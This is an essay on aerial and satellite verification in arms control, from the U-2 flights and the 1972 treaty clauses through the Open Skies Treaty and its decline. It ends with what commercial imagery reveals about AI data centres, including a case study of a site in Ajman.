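### Bombers, missiles and targets

The US Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 of its new Bison long-range bombers. The alarm came partly from a 1955 air show, where ten aircraft circled out of sight and flew past again, and observers reported more than 30. In the July flights, the U-2 photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them. The White House used this evidence to refuse the Air Force more B-52 bombers.

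However, it could not say how it knew. When the CIA lowered its estimates of Bison production that November, some members of Congress suspected the White House of cutting the figures to save money. With photographs from an agreed flight, the administration could have answered them in public.

Missiles were harder to count than bombers. In February 1959 the secretary of defence, Neil McElroy, told senators that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many operational intercontinental missiles as the United States. The existing Soviet missile was so large that analysts expected to find it only near railways, so the CIA wanted to fly along the lines and look for launch sites. A flight in February 1960 found none. The Air Force still claimed that as many as 100 missiles were deployed, while the Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that there were any. One flight along a few railways had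 little chance of finding a small force in so large a country, so the lack of missiles in its photographs changed few minds. The Air Force museum credits U-2 photographs with helping to disprove both the bomber gap and the missile gap, but the argument about missiles was still unresolved when the flights ended.

By then the aircraft had photographed about 15 percent of Soviet territory. Eisenhower had argued in 1955 that aerial observation would reassure both sides. The photographs helped him resist demands for more bombers and missiles, but the flights gave the Soviet government no comparable view of the United States.

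The U-2 flights also served American intelligence, as Khrushchev had complained aerial photography would. Before the U-2, most American information about targets dated from the Second World War or soon after. Pedlow and Welzenbach count better targeting among the programme's greatest contributions, because the photographs revealed many new targets and showed exactly where others were. They still judge that the flights improved relations on balance, since without them Eisenhower might have had to accept a large and provocative arms build-up. This is the CIA's judgement of its own programme, though the refusal of extra B-52s gives it some support.

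### The shooting down of 1 May 1960

In February 1960 Eisenhower told his intelligence advisers that his reputation for honesty was his main asset at the coming summit. He warned that if a U-2 went down during the talks, the Soviets could display it in Moscow and ruin his effectiveness. He banned flights after 1 May because the four powers were due to meet in Paris on 16 May.

Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan on 1 May to make the first U-2 flight all the way across the Soviet Union. It was a public holiday with little air traffic, and Soviet radar picked him up before he reached the border. Near Sverdlovsk an anti-aircraft missile exploded just behind his aircraft at 70,500 feet. Another missile from the same salvo hit a Soviet fighter chasing him. Powers parachuted out and was captured, and much of the U-2 survived the crash.

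The American government announced that a weather research plane had gone missing in Turkey. Two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, had suggested in 1956 that the government admit to its spy flights and say that they guarded against surprise attack, but officials had kept the weather story. On 5 May 1960 Khrushchev announced that his forces had brought down a spy plane, without mentioning the pilot. The Americans repeated their story with more detail. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that the pilot, Powers, was alive and had confessed. Eisenhower took personal responsibility on 11 May.

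In his *Summit Conference Statement* in Paris, Khrushchev (1960) demanded that the United States condemn the flight, renounce further flights and punish those responsible. Eisenhower replied that he had suspended the flights and would not resume them, but he refused to apologise, and the summit ended. Khrushchev proposed trying again in six to eight months.

Khrushchev blamed Washington for declaring spy flights official policy, while Eisenhower accused Khrushchev of being determined to wreck the conference. Khrushchev had known about the overflights since 1956 but did not mention them in his private talks with Eisenhower in September 1959. The public exposure of the flights and Eisenhower's decision to defend them seem to have made it much harder for Khrushchev to keep ignoring them.

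Eisenhower had brought a new version of his 1955 idea to Paris. He wanted the United Nations to conduct aerial surveillance of every country that agreed to it, and said the United States would accept the flights over its own territory. UN control might have answered some of the objections to American crews, but he announced the plan two weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane.

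### How Moscow came to accept satellites

In August 1960, three months after the Paris summit, the United States recovered the first film from a photographic satellite, part of a programme called CORONA. The early satellites orbited for about a day and then dropped their film to earth in a capsule. Several more days could pass before analysts in Washington saw the pictures, which were coarser than the U-2's but covered far more ground. They could show a submarine or a tank, but not in much detail. From 1963 a second type of satellite, GAMBIT, took close-up pictures of selected sites, and these were about as sharp as the U-2's.

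In 1968 the intelligence agencies could state flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the previous year. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, they were confident that CORONA satellites would have photographed any. The U-2 had never covered enough of the country to support such a claim.

The Soviet Union at first tried to have this kind of observation declared illegitimate. United Nations records show that on 10 September 1962 the Soviet delegate gave a UN committee a draft declaration on outer space. A legal paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American satellites, quotes the clause that called the use of satellites to collect intelligence on foreign territory "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". The newspaper report *Russia Proposes World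 Space Pact* shows that Moscow was still pressing for the clause in April 1963. But the declaration that the General Assembly adopted that December left it out, and the Soviet Union accepted the text.

By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites to protect. When it began negotiating limits on nuclear weapons with the United States in November 1969, neither government would discuss its satellites openly. But during informal talks in 1970, American officials noted the Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability". The two delegations reached an implied understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's means of observation or depart from normal building practices to hide things. The Soviet Union was testing anti-satellite weapons in the autumn of 1970, so it did not accept satellites simply because it had no prospect of attacking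 them.

The United States and the Soviet Union both had satellites in use, so both stood to lose if attacks on satellites became normal. The Soviet Union had no similar reason to accept spy planes, because it gained nothing from the U-2 and could eventually shoot it down.

### Non-interference and concealment

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that limited launchers for long-range missiles. Both relied on national technical means of verification, such as spy satellites, with no inspectors on the ground.

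1. Each party uses its national technical means to check compliance, in a way consistent with generally recognised principles of international law.
2. Each party undertakes not to interfere with the other's national technical means when they operate in that way.
3. Each party undertakes not to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification by those means. It need not change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul.

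The second paragraph bans interference with satellites, and the third bans concealment from them. The treaty needed both bans because a state could hide a forbidden launch site either by blinding the satellite with a laser or by putting a roof over the site.

The first paragraph limits this protection to lawful observation. That includes observation by satellite, because no state owns the space a satellite passes through, but not by a U-2 over Sverdlovsk, which would violate Soviet airspace. The 1972 agreements therefore accepted observation from orbit without creating any right of overflight.

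Under the exception for current practices, a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so, but a new roof intended to hide submarines from satellites would break the rule. To prove a violation, the other side would need to know what was normal before the treaty and why the practice had changed. Neither clause requires a state to open a building or explain what is inside.

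American negotiators wanted to record an agreed interpretation that current ways of using national technical means were lawful. In February 1972 the Soviet delegation said it would answer any such statement by declaring that Article XII was adequate. An NRO officer, Major Harold Coyle, noted the fear that without the statement Moscow might later challenge satellites or listening posts in third countries. The NRO did not want the government to admit publicly that it operated spy satellites, and the term "national technical means" was convenient because it let both sides protect the satellites without naming them.

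### Limits of the 1972 protection

Satellites were best at verifying limits on things that were large and countable. The missile defence treaty allowed each country two sites, and regular satellite photographs of the whole Soviet Union would probably show the construction of a third. It was much harder to tell whether an anti-aircraft missile had acquired some ability to stop ballistic missiles. According to a later NRO paper, the clauses protected observation only of what the agreements limited, which was a shrinking share of what affected the strategic balance.

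The satellites also made it harder to choose what to limit. In 1969 American officials considered banning tests of missiles that release several warheads. They might have enforced the ban by forbidding the release of multiple objects in space, but reconnaissance satellites released several film capsules. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reported that his office could find no definition that would reliably distinguish the release of warheads from the release of capsules. The 1972 agreements left limits on multiple warheads for later.

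The treaty did not define interference or deliberate concealment in detail, so the two governments could agree to ban them and still dispute what counted as a violation. In the mid-1980s the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* accused the Soviet Union of jamming American satellites that monitored missile tests, and of encrypting the radio signals its missiles sent during those tests. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, relied on press reports and used them to argue for an American anti-satellite weapon, so its account does not establish that the jamming took place.

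### Multilateral versions of the clauses

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) look for lessons for an AI agreement in a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The database holds 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They report that all ten non-interference clauses and all seven bans on concealment in the database come from bilateral treaties, and infer that a multilateral AI treaty that protected national technical means would be new.

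Article XV of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, forbids interference with "national or multinational technical means" of verification, so it also covers equipment that several states operate together. It bans concealment that impedes verification, except for cover used in normal training, maintenance or operations. Although the treaty balanced two alliances, it is not bilateral, because its obligations bind each state individually.

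The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was open to every state from the start, though it has not entered into force. Article IV allows parties to use information from national technical means and forbids interference with those means. It contains no general ban on concealment and preserves each state's right to protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty.

By 1996, states had written non-interference into two multilateral agreements and a ban on concealment into one of them, so negotiators of a multilateral AI agreement would have wording to start from. The count may still accurately describe how the database classifies its entries, and such clauses may well be more common in bilateral treaties.

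### Imposed flights over Iraq

The UN Security Council imposed aerial observation on Iraq after its defeat in the Gulf War. Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, the resolution also created a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify most of this disarmament, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme.

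An American U-2 began flying over Iraq for UNSCOM in August 1991. Iraq protested that the resolution did not mention aerial surveillance. Within days the Security Council adopted Resolution 707, which demanded full disclosure and immediate access for the inspectors, as the Washington Institute describes. It also required Iraq to let the inspectors fly throughout the country. Unlike a state that negotiates an overflight agreement, Iraq could not set a quota of flights or choose the sensors.

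Iraq could still threaten the aircraft. According to a UN chronology, the UN Security Council reaffirmed the right to fly in April 1992 after Iraqi threats, and Iraq then said it planned no military action against the flights. In the autumn of 1997, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, demanded that UNSCOM withdraw its cover for the U-2, which he said "had been spying on Iraq and its leadership". UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, postponed two flights that November while UN envoys were in Baghdad, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation.

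Aziz's complaint resembled Khrushchev's in 1955, but Iraq had a more immediate reason to worry that the flights would help select targets. The United States, which supplied the aircraft, was prepared to bomb Iraq and did so in December 1998. Iraq had asked in 1991 for confirmation that the UN would hold all the photographs and use them only for inspection, and complained that it never received a satisfactory answer.

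Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a new commission, UNMOVIC. Iraq accepted U-2 flights the following February, under heavy pressure. PBS (2003) reported that Saddam Hussein wanted American and British forces to stop firing on Iraq's air defences while the aircraft were overhead. The U-2s carried UN markings and flew where the inspectors directed, but the United States owned and operated them, according to UN News' *UN inspectors carry out first U-2 surveillance flights in Iraq* (2003). French Mirage IV jets soon joined them, and the UN hoped to add Russian aircraft and German drones. Using several countries' aircraft would have made the inspectors less dependent on the United States.

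The inspectors used the flights alongside ground visits. UN News' *UN weapons inspectors make first Mirage IV surveillance flight in Iraq* (2003) reports that, the day after the flight, chemical teams were destroying shells filled with mustard agent while a biological team watched workers dig for fragments of bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991. Aerial photographs could help inspectors choose where to go and show whether vehicles had left a site, but only people on the ground could identify what was in a shell or check Iraq's account of the destroyed bombs. The U-2 had been flying for UNMOVIC for only about a month when the UN withdrew its inspectors in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

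## The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies and its decline

In the autumn of 1991, diplomats from NATO and the former Warsaw Pact states met in Vienna to negotiate how their countries would accept foreign observation flights. Their governments signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It opened the whole territory of its parties, from Vancouver to Vladivostok, to these flights. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

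### Why Bush tried again and Moscow agreed

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in a speech at Texas A&M University on 12 May 1989. *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block, 1999), a history published by the US Defense Department, explains that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was making so many arms control offers at the time that they sometimes overshadowed American ones. Bush wanted to regain the initiative and to find out whether glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, extended to the Soviet armed forces.

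American officials first considered an agreement between only the two superpowers, as in 1955. Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney, argued for including their allies. According to Dunay and colleagues, a wider agreement could loosen Moscow's hold on the smaller Warsaw Pact states and let countries without satellites make their own observations. The US government had not briefed its NATO allies before the speech and had planned little beyond it. It then had to decide how much observation of the United States it could accept. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies concluded that they could tolerate one Warsaw Pact flight a week if they had enough notice.

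Gorbachev agreed to negotiate in September 1989. Rejecting the flights would have been hard to reconcile with glasnost, and the old Soviet objections had also weakened. Khrushchev had complained that Eisenhower's plan would not reduce armaments, but in 1989 the two alliances were already negotiating cuts in tanks and artillery. American satellites had been photographing Soviet bases for almost thirty years, so keeping their locations secret protected much less than it had in 1955. The Soviet Union had also accepted inspection from the air in the Stockholm Document of 1986, although its delegation had resisted until 20 days before the Stockholm conference closed.

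Soviet strategists also stood to gain, because they considered flights over the United States very important and had no other way to make them.

### Soviet demands and the final bargain

The Canadian trial flight over Hungary took place in January 1990, five weeks before foreign ministers opened the negotiations in Ottawa. The aircraft carried no sensors, so the trial could not settle what foreign crews should be able to record.

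In Ottawa the Soviet delegation wanted only cheap sensors that revealed little. At the next round, in Budapest that spring, it accepted radar as well as optical cameras, but only if the radar's ground resolution was no finer than 10 metres, which is too coarse to show a vehicle. NATO countries wanted many more instruments, and their Budapest draft included infrared sensors, air samplers and devices for measuring gravity and magnetic fields. For optical cameras, Clear and Block report that the Soviet Union and its allies wanted a resolution limit of 30 centimetres, while NATO countries wanted 15.

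Because it feared hidden sensors, the Soviet delegation also insisted that the observed state supply the aircraft. NATO countries wanted to use their own planes, partly to avoid depending on Soviet equipment.

The third dispute was over closed areas. Moscow claimed the right to exclude some places for national security and to close others temporarily, for instance during a space launch. It later asked aircraft to stay above 10,000 metres over nuclear power stations, chemical plants and densely populated areas. It also wanted flights over American bases in countries outside the agreement, such as the Philippines. Bulganin had complained in 1955 that overseas bases were left out, but the United States could not consent to such flights on behalf of other governments.

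Foreign ministers had reserved 11 and 12 May 1990 for a signing ceremony in Budapest, but there was no agreed treaty to sign. The Soviet Union had lost its allies' support on closed areas, and it had become clear that they, like the Western states, were mainly interested in flying over Soviet territory. The Soviet Union still would not accept the Western terms, and negotiations on German unification and conventional forces took priority.

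Later in 1990, the American secretary of state, James Baker, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, worked out the main exchange. The Soviet Union would open its entire territory, and in return an observed state could require visitors to use its own aircraft, which became known as the taxi option. The talks still stalled until Soviet hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. When delegations met again in September, the Soviet negotiators had no new instructions but behaved as if flexible ones were about to arrive. According to Clear and Block, the Soviet delegation agreed to open the whole country at the Vienna round that November. The United States did not fully accept the taxi option until January 1992, after Russia had taken the Soviet seat.

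Both sides made substantial concessions. Moscow dropped its demand to close areas for national security and accepted infrared sensors and higher-resolution radar. NATO accepted the 30-centimetre limit on optical resolution, gave up its more exotic instruments and agreed that every party could obtain the images. Western governments also made the taxi option, in which the host supplied the aircraft, less attractive to a host that wanted to limit observation. Once the treaty was fully in effect, the host's aircraft had to carry every permitted type of sensor, and its optical cameras had to achieve 30-centimetre resolution.

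After the signing, the Soviet collapse delayed the treaty's entry into force, which required ratification by every state with a quota of eight or more flights. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine ratified it only in 2000 and 2001. In the meantime, governments made nearly 400 trial flights, during which crews photographed Russian missile silos and flew over the White House. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002, and regular flights began that August.

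### A mission from notice to photographs

An observing state needs a quota before it can plan a mission. The *Treaty on Open Skies* assigns each party a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept each year. The United States had 42, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Germany had 12 and Portugal two. A state's active quota, the number of flights it may make, cannot exceed its passive quota. No state may use more than half of another's passive quota, so the United States could not make all the flights over Russia.

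Almost every party wanted to fly over Russia or Ukraine. The first distribution, which capped passive quotas at 75 percent, gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus. Germany, France and Britain received three each, and others received fewer. Russia and Belarus received four flights over the United States. States revise the distribution each year in the Open Skies Consultative Commission in Vienna, which decides by consensus.

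A state that wants to use one of its remaining observation flights must give notice at least 72 hours before its crew arrives, so notice given at noon on a Monday allows the crew to land at noon on Thursday at the earliest. The notice lists the crew members and the approximate distance they intend to fly, but not the route. The host must reply within 24 hours and say whether it will supply the aircraft.

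When the aircraft arrives, officials check that its sensors are still covered, because the crew may not record anything on the way to the starting airfield. The host then inspects the aircraft for up to eight hours. If the host has supplied the aircraft, the visitors inspect its sensors instead. Either side can ask to test a sensor by flying over a calibration target, a pattern of black and white bars on the ground.

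The crew also hands over its mission plan at least 24 hours before take-off. If it does so as soon as it lands, it can fly at noon on Friday. The host will then have had 96 hours' notice of the flight but only 24 hours' notice of the route. NATO's 1989 proposal would have given about half as much notice of the flight and the same notice of the route.

The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, citing bad weather, an unusable airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules. If it has declared an area hazardous, it must explain the danger and then stop the dangerous activity or suggest another height, route or time. It cannot use the danger to rule out all observation of the area. If the two sides cannot agree within eight hours, the visitors may cancel without the flight counting against their quota.

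The aircraft flies in straight lines between the points in its flight plan. It may not circle a site, and it normally may not cross its own path at the same place more than once. Escorts from the observed state sit on board, including one at each sensor control station. The flight takes priority over ordinary air traffic, and a trial flight over Frankfurt stopped all other flights at the airport for about an hour and a half.

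A mission over a large country can take several days and include refuelling stops. According to Clear and Block, the maximum flight distance was 660 kilometres over Bulgaria and 6,500 over Russia. The crew must finish within 96 hours of its scheduled arrival (in this example, by noon on the second Monday), though a test flight can extend the deadline by up to 24 hours. If clouds cover the target on Friday, the crew can wait for a better day.

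The crew may not transmit images during the flight. After landing, officials from both states seal the film in containers, and the state that develops it must let two people from the other state watch. The observed state gets a complete copy. The observing state sends a report to every other party within seven days of leaving, and any of them can then buy copies of the images. By contrast, Article VII(4) of the Antarctic Treaty sets no quota, requires no notice and creates no duty to share.

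### Sensor limits and the height of the aircraft

The treaty allows four types of sensor.

| Sensor | Finest ground resolution allowed | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 30 centimetres | Black-and-white photographs that show the general type of a vehicle or aircraft |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres | Images that the crew can view during the flight |
| Infrared line scanner | 50 centimetres | Heat images, by day or night |
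| Sideways-looking radar | 3 metres | Large objects such as buildings, airfields and ships, through cloud or in darkness |

The aircraft may carry one panoramic camera and three ordinary ones, one pointing down and one to each side. Together they may cover the ground up to 50 kilometres on each side of the route. The treaty barred infrared scanners until 2006 unless both states agreed. It also forbids equipment for intercepting radio signals and requires that the same sensors be commercially available to every party.

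Because a camera records finer detail as the aircraft descends, the treaty turns the 30-centimetre limit into a minimum height for each camera. To find that height, a crew photographs groups of black and white bars of different widths on the ground. Experts from several states examine the film and identify the narrowest bars they can tell apart. The minimum height is roughly the height at which those bars are each 30 centimetres wide, after a correction for the contrast between them.

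Simple geometry shows how this works. Let *f* be the focal length of the lens, *w* the width of the smallest detail that the film can record, and *G* the ground resolution. The height *H* is then

*H* = *G* × *f* / *w*

Take an imaginary camera with a focal length of 150 millimetres and film that can record details 0.0125 millimetres wide. For a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, or 0.3 metres, the minimum height is

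0.3 m × 150 mm / 0.0125 mm = 3,600 m

At 1,800 metres the same camera would have a resolution of 15 centimetres, which the treaty forbids. At 7,200 metres it would have a resolution of 60 centimetres, which is legal but less useful.

If there is cloud at 2,000 metres, an aircraft with the stronger lens cannot fly below it without breaking the 30-centimetre resolution limit. A 75-millimetre lens lowers the minimum height to 1,800 metres, so the crew can fly under the cloud and still get 30-centimetre images. A weaker lens can therefore work better in bad weather, although each photograph covers no more ground than the stronger lens would cover from twice the height. The American aircraft carried cameras for both low and high flight. Clear and Block give a working height of about 5,000 feet (1,500 metres) for its ordinary cameras and up to about 40,000 feet for its panoramic one.

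The photographs were less sharp than the 30-centimetre figure suggests. Air photographers traditionally measure resolution as the smallest distance between two objects that still look separate, and Article II of the treaty defines it in much the same way. But an annex uses the width of a single bar. Two black bars 30 centimetres wide, separated by a white bar of the same width, have centres 60 centimetres apart, so Dunay and colleagues put the limit at about 60 centimetres by the traditional measure. They say the commission's choice of the coarser standard surprised many observers, though the negotiators had apparently had it in mind before the signing. Analysts could still tell a car from a lorry or a tank.

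### Use and disputes

The parties had made 500 flights by August 2008 and 1,000 by August 2013, according to *Treaty on Open Skies*, a chronology kept by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. They made about 100 flights a year between those dates. The total was about 1,500 by the time the United States left, so the annual average after August 2013 was lower by roughly a quarter or more.

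The flights continued through years of bad relations, but disputes accumulated. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed exclave between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. Russia said that long, winding flights disrupted civil aviation in a small area. The United States considered the limit a violation because crews could no longer cover the region properly as part of a single longer mission over Russia.

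Each side can find support in the treaty's wording. A state may set a separate maximum flight distance for a detached part of its territory that lies less than 600 kilometres from the mainland, but only if the ordinary rule does not cover that part. Under the ordinary rule, every point must lie within 35 percent of the maximum flight distance from an airfield where missions can start. Russia's shortest maximum distance was 5,000 kilometres, which puts the 35 percent limit at 1,750 kilometres. Kaliningrad is only about 1,000 kilometres from Kubinka, a designated airfield near Moscow, so on this reading the exception does not apply. Russia could answer that the treaty states the ordinary rule for mainland territory and lets a state choose whether to extend it to detached parts. Even then, the state must specify the separate distance in the treaty's annex, and a limit that other parties had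 not accepted is harder to reconcile with that requirement.

The treaty bars observation aircraft from flying within 10 kilometres of the border with a country outside the treaty. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states and applied this rule to its border with them. Georgia, a party to the treaty, and nearly all other governments regard both regions as Georgian territory. For them, the border was between two parties and the restriction did not apply.

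Observers lost little information by staying out of the corridor, since an aircraft could photograph much of it from the side. But a government that planned its flight around the corridor risked appearing to accept the Russian position. An article like the Antarctic Treaty's on territorial claims would have removed that risk, but the Treaty on Open Skies has no equivalent.

Turkey refused a Russian flight in February 2016, about ten weeks after it had shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border. According to NTI, the Russians wanted to fly along that border and over airfields that housed NATO warplanes. Syria was outside the treaty, so Turkey could have kept the aircraft 10 kilometres from the border, but the treaty did not allow it to close the airfields for reasons of national security. The refusal shows that NATO members, like Russia, broke this rule when a flight came at a sensitive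 time. In April 2014, Russia had cancelled an American flight that might have recorded its military activity near Ukraine.

The dispute over digital sensors began the same month as the Turkish refusal, when Russia asked to use a digital camera over the United States. Russia had objected to electronic cameras during the original negotiations because Western ones were better, but it was now the first to use them. Three US House committee chairmen urged President Obama to refuse, calling the cameras a way to expand Russian espionage. The United States approved them in June 2016.

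Digital cameras must meet the same 30-centimetre resolution limit as film cameras, and the same kind of test can set the minimum height for using them. But a computer can process digital images faster than film and bring out faint details more easily. The committee chairmen had a point about intelligence, which any flight collects. Their case against the treaty was weaker, because the parties had always intended to update the sensors and the United States could use digital cameras too.

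The consultative commission could discuss these complaints, but it decided by consensus, so any state could block a decision, including the state a complaint concerned. Turkey had used this power to keep Cyprus from joining.

### The two withdrawals

By 2017 the United States and Russia were answering each other's restrictions with their own. The United States announced limits on Russian flights over Alaska and Hawaii in response to the Kaliningrad rule, and stopped Russian crews from staying overnight at bases in Georgia and South Dakota. Russia barred American missions from starting at three of its military airfields. In 2018 Congress suspended funding until Russia complied fully, and the United States made no routine flights over Russia that year. The two American observation aircraft were also wearing out, and the House Armed Services Committee had blocked an Air Force plan to replace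 them.

Routine flights resumed in February 2019, and Russia flew over the western United States the following month. But in May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November, after the six months' notice the treaty requires.

Russian violations had restricted flights over small parts of Russia, but by leaving the treaty, the United States lost the right to fly over any of the country. Withdrawal makes sense as a response only if American officials thought the flights were worth little to them, or that tolerating the violations would weaken other agreements.

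Russian crews could then no longer fly over the United States, but Canadian and European aircraft could still photograph Russian territory under the treaty. In January 2021 Russia announced that it would begin to withdraw. The lower house of its parliament adopted the withdrawal bill that May, on the grounds that Washington could still obtain images from its allies. The treaty allows the images to be used only for its own purposes, but it provides no way to track what an allied government does with its copies. Later that month the new American administration told Moscow that it would not rejoin the treaty, and Russia's withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021.

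The treaty remains in force without the United States and Russia. NTI lists 33 remaining parties. Most are members of NATO, including Finland and Sweden, which were neutral when they joined the treaty. In 2025–26 the parties can still fly over one another under quotas that they review each year, keep their crews and aircraft certified, and share the photographs. These flights can train crews or record flood damage, but the parties rarely need them to reassure one another. NTI still lists Belarus as a party, although it shared a joint quota with Russia. Flights over Ukraine, the other country that most parties wanted to observe, were no longer feasible after Russia invaded in February 2022.

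The remaining parties may also want to keep the treaty so that they could readmit Russia or the United States without negotiating a new one. But all of them would have to consent, and the Kaliningrad and Georgian disputes would remain.

### Whether satellites made the flights redundant

In January 2014 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended delaying an upgrade of the American observation aircraft because satellite images had become so easy to obtain. The argument that satellites make the flights redundant has grown stronger since the 1990s. When Dunay and colleagues wrote in 2004, the best commercial satellite had a resolution of 60 centimetres, compared with 30 centimetres for the treaty's cameras. Commercial satellites have since reached about 30 centimetres. Unlike treaty flights, they are not subject to quotas, and their operators do not give the observed state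 four days' notice.

Satellites can also cover far more ground. An aircraft that photographed the full 50 kilometres on each side of a 6,500-kilometre route would cover 650,000 square kilometres. Photographing Russia once would take about 26 such flights, and in the first distribution all the other parties together had 28 a year. A state could therefore use the flights to examine places it already suspected, but not to watch the whole country for a surprise.

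The flights probably added little to what the American government could already see, but they mattered more to its allies. Joe Clark, Canada's foreign minister when Bush made his proposal, argued that other countries could not stop the superpowers' satellites from observing them and had no comparable means of observing back. The treaty allowed a country without a suitable aircraft to borrow one, send its own people on another state's mission or buy the photographs. Such countries can now turn to commercial satellites instead, but the treaty gives its parties a right to the images from its flights, while a satellite company can refuse to sell, and the government that licenses it can tell it to refuse.

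The shared images were also hard to dispute. Both states had inspected the camera, watched the film being developed and kept a copy, so the host could hardly claim that a photograph later published by the observing state was a forgery. With a satellite image, other governments have to trust the state or company that supplied it. This difference has narrowed now that several companies can photograph the same place, because forgery is also unlikely when independent suppliers' images agree. Neither kind of image proves what the people in it intend. In the winter of 2021–22, commercial satellite images showed Russian forces gathering near Ukraine, but Russia denied that it was going to invade.

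Flying beneath cloud is an advantage only if the crew has a camera with a low enough minimum height and the cloud is high enough for the aircraft to fly safely below it. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud at any time, and their images are now much sharper than those from the treaty's 3-metre radar. But a radar image is harder to interpret than a photograph, so a crew flying under the cloud may still identify a vehicle that the satellite only detects.

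Redundancy with satellites does not explain the withdrawals very well either. The United States gave Russian violations as its reason, and Russia complained that the Americans would still get photographs of Russia from their allies. Russia's complaint would have had little substance if satellites had made the photographs worthless, although it may have objected mainly to the loss of reciprocity.

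Governments can also use a flight to send a political message, which a satellite's routine pass cannot do. On 6 December 2018, less than two weeks after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, the United States and its partners flew over Ukraine at its request, outside the normal quotas. Washington said the purpose was to show Russia its commitment to Ukraine's defence. Observers thought the aircraft had probably not gone near the contested areas, so the photographs were probably of little value. A host country can block a flight, however, as Russia did in April 2014 when it cancelled one that might have photographed its forces near the border. American satellites could still photograph those forces without Russia's permission.

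## What aircraft and satellites can see of AI data centres

Commercial satellites that can photograph troops near a border can also photograph AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has used satellite images and public records to study 99 such data centres. An analyst can see the outside of each building and the equipment around it. The analyst can use the equipment to estimate how much electricity the site could use, and then use that figure to estimate how many chips it could run, but each step adds error.

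### What stands outside the halls

A data centre needs heavy equipment to bring in electricity and large machines to carry away the heat that nearly all of that electricity becomes. At big sites most of this equipment stands in the open. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes what this equipment looks like at sites that can draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

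| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building on the site, usually with a flat, pale roof | A warehouse can look the same, but has lorries and loading bays around it |
| Substation | A grey concrete yard with transformers and thin steel frames | Some countries put substations indoors |
| Gas turbines | Large units in neat rows, with round exhaust stacks | Many sites take their power from a plant elsewhere |
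| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes beside the hall, without fans | They resemble shipping containers |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large fans on top | Other cooling machines also have large fans |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with a grid of small fans | The fans show up only in very sharp images |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation to tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, because no single feature is enough to identify one.

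Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres per pixel, show cleared land and new roofs. The Federation of American Scientists found that analysts need about 50 centimetres per pixel to identify the equipment in general terms, and finer than 30 centimetres to make out the fans on a chiller. Thirty centimetres is about the limit for commercial satellites, as it was for the 1992 treaty's cameras. Aircraft can capture finer detail. *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data*, a 2022 review of how researchers map energy systems from above, lists aircraft and drones as the sources of images finer than 30 centimetres.

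The roof hides the chips, the racks that hold them and the network that connects them. Analysts can look at images taken before the roof went on, when the foundations may show where the rows of racks will stand. But a photograph of a finished hall looks the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. It also does not show who is using the chips, and companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

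A data centre may not contain AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of the power used by data centres went to computing other than AI. AI chips run hot, so their cooling equipment might reveal them, but Scher and Thiergart expect a government could disguise the difference fairly easily.

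### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists used a building site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, to test what satellite images could add to company announcements. On 15 October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced that it had broken ground there on a 100-megawatt data centre. A Sentinel-2 satellite image from the day before supported the announcement, showing the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth.

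The next claim was less accurate. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end. The 18-day gap leaves some room for doubt, but images from 28 May and 10 June leave much less, because they show pale slabs, probably concrete, covering the dark foundation layer. The metal frame did not seem close to completion until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists concedes. The company had originally promised to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said the first phase would be finished in December 2026, which fits the images much better.

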